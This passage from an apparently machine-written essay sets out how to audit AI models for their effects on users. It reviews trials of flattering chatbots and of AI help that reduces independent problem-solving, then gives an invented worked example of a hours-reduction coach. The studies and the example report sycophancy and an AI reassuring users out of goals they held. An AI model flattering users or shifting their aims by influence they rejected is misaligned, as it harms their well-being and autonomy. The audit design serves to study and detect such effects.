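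Asking only the people who followed the advice would have given a different impression, because they rated its effect on how they felt about one point higher, on a five-point scale, than people who hadn't followed it. But the gap was just as large in the control group, so it is little evidence of the value of personal advice. Between 6% and 8% of people in each group got worse on a standard screening test for depression or anxiety, and without a control group an auditor might have blamed the advice. Everyone in the trial talked to an AI, so the trial can't show how they would have fared with no AI at all.

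This trial tests the later self's judgement and well-being. It covers a single conversation and doesn't measure whether the person's aims changed.

In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) come closer to measuring that. They randomly assigned 1,364 American adults to a flattering, neutral or challenging version of GPT-4o, or to no AI. Those with an AI discussed personal dilemmas with it 12 times over three weeks. Earlier experiments by Cheng and colleagues measured the effects of flattery after a single conversation or reply.

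People who used the flattering version rated their satisfaction with real-world social interactions at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 for the neutral version. The difference is 0.2 standard deviations, so about 58% of the neutral group were more satisfied than the average person in the flattered group. The flattered group spent as much time with other people as before, so the change was in how they felt about that time. The gap between how inclined they were to ask friends and family for advice and how inclined they were to ask the AI was also 0.37 points smaller.

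These people hadn't asked for an AI that made their friends less satisfying. In a separate study of 228 people, participants said emotional support mattered much more to them from someone close than from an AI. But when 500 others briefly tried all three versions, 54.6% chose to continue with the flattering one. An auditor who relied on that choice would have approved the version with the worse effect on people's social lives. Ibrahim and colleagues reported the flattering version's effects relative to the neutral one, so their figures don't show whether a neutral assistant is better than none.

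Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) ran a four-week trial of chatbot use with 981 people. They randomly assigned people to text or voice and to different kinds of conversation, but let them decide how long to talk. People who used the chatbot more each day were lonelier and more dependent on it, but the loneliness may have come first and led them to talk to it more. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) describes a 28-day trial with the same design, and the two may share participants. Participants said before and after the trial whom they would choose to talk to about personal issues, and AI support shifted these preferences even when people hadn't chosen it. This question is worth reusing, but everyone in the trial used ChatGPT, so there was no comparison group without an assistant.

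*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) tested how people performed after losing access to AI help. In the first experiment, some participants worked on 12 fraction problems with GPT-5 available, while others worked alone. The researchers then removed the AI without warning and gave everyone three more problems. The GPT-5 group solved 57% of these, compared with 74% for the others, and skipped 20%, compared with 11%.

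The comparison was unfair because the researchers excluded people who solved too few of the early problems, and weak participants could pass that check with an AI's help. A second experiment, which analysed 585 people, instead used a test taken before the AI was available. The gap shrank to 6 points (71% against 77%), and the difference in skipping was no longer significant. People who said they had mostly asked for answers did worst, at 65%, while those who had asked for hints scored 76%. Participants chose how to use the AI, so that choice may not have caused the difference.

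Each experiment took about 15 minutes, so it shows an immediate effect, not a lasting loss of skill. An auditor also can't tell from a measure of ability alone whether the assistant served the person badly. Someone who wants to learn fractions has lost something, but someone who only needs to halve a recipe may not mind.

### What a longer trial has to cope with

An assistant's effects on its users may take time to appear. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) reports a month-long trial in which people who discussed emotional issues with an AI ended with slightly worse emotional health (by 0.06 standard deviations) than those who discussed politics. A single conversation had no such effect.

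Detecting small effects requires many participants. In a simple comparison, an auditor needs about 390 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations, and about 4,400 for a difference of 0.06. An audit should also be able to detect good effects. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026), a randomised trial of a well-being app for students, found small improvements in loneliness and sense of belonging.

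Long studies lose participants. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of the chatbot app Character.AI and reached only 439, or 37%, about a year later. Of those, 108 had stopped using chatbots. The study corrected statistically for the missing people, but such corrections depend on assumptions about why people dropped out. An auditor should try as hard to reach people who stop using the assistant as those who continue, since some may have stopped because it served them badly.

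### One audit built from these parts

None of these studies combines a record of what each person wanted, a group without the assistant, and a later question about whether people accept how they changed. An audit that did would have five steps:

1. Before anyone uses the assistant, each participant writes down what they want from it, how much that matters to them, and which ways of changing their mind they would accept. The auditor keeps this record, and neither the assistant nor its developer can edit it.
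2. The auditor assigns people at random to use the assistant or to wait for it.
3. Users rate each session as soon as it ends.
4. After several months, and a fortnight without the assistant, both groups answer the original questions again. The auditor also checks what they have done, because people can misremember.
5. Each person whose aims have changed sees their first answers and a dated record of what happened in between. The auditor then asks, "Do you accept how you came to change your mind?"

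The auditor should run staged conflicts and compliance tests first, since they cost little and may reveal faults before real people meet them.

### A worked example

Suppose a company sells an AI coach for people who want to work shorter hours (all figures here are invented). In staged conversations, the coach reminds simulated users of their goal in 92 of 100 cases where they lapse, and stops pursuing the goal in 85 of 100 cases where they have good reason to drop it. It also complies with 90% of its developer's rules, so it passes both of the tests that are easier to run.

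The auditor then recruits 2,000 people who say they want to cut their hours, and gives the coach to half of them for three months.

| Invented result | With the coach | Without it | What it tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rated their sessions well at once | 85% | No sessions | The self just after a session |
| Content with their hours at the end | 70% | 50% | The later self |
| Cut their hours as planned | 30% | 30% | The self who signed up |
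| No longer wanted to cut them | 45% | 20% | Change in what people want |
| Rejected how they had changed | 18% | 2% | The later self, after seeing the record |

People with the coach were no more likely to cut their hours. They were more content partly because many had stopped wanting to. If the company had collected only the first two results, it would have missed this and could have advertised the coach as a success. Without the coach, 200 people in 1,000 changed their minds, perhaps because they got a better manager or needed the money. With it, 450 in 1,000 did, so the coach accounts for about 250 of the changes, although the auditor can't tell which people those were.

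Of the 450, 180 rejected how they had changed, compared with 20 of the 200 in the other group. So 160 more people regretted their change than would have without the coach. Seeing a dated record might itself prompt people to complain, so everyone kept a short fortnightly diary, and the auditor showed the other group theirs too.

The remaining 270 accepted their change, but the coach may have shaped that answer too. In their first statements, most had written that the coach could change their mind with facts about pay or pensions, but not by making them feel better about long hours. Two readers who don't know anyone's final answers go through the coach's messages to these 270 people. Suppose they find that the coach mainly reassured 170 of them. Those people now approve of a change brought about by a kind of influence they had earlier refused, so the auditor should report their cases as disputed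 and not count them as successes.

These figures assume that everyone answered. In the trial by Ibrahim and colleagues, 15.7% of people with an AI didn't complete all their sessions. If 150 of the coach's users had dropped out before the final questions, the auditor might have missed up to 150 people who rejected their change.

The auditor should also set the limit for failure before seeing any results, because a company can explain away almost any figure afterwards. Suppose the coach may add at most 3 percentage points to the share of people who reject how they changed. It adds 16, so it fails. In its messages, the coach kept telling people that their hours were normal when it could have asked what was stopping them from leaving at five, so the company should probably fix that first. It should test the new version on different people, because the first group have read their own records and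 know what the auditor is looking for.
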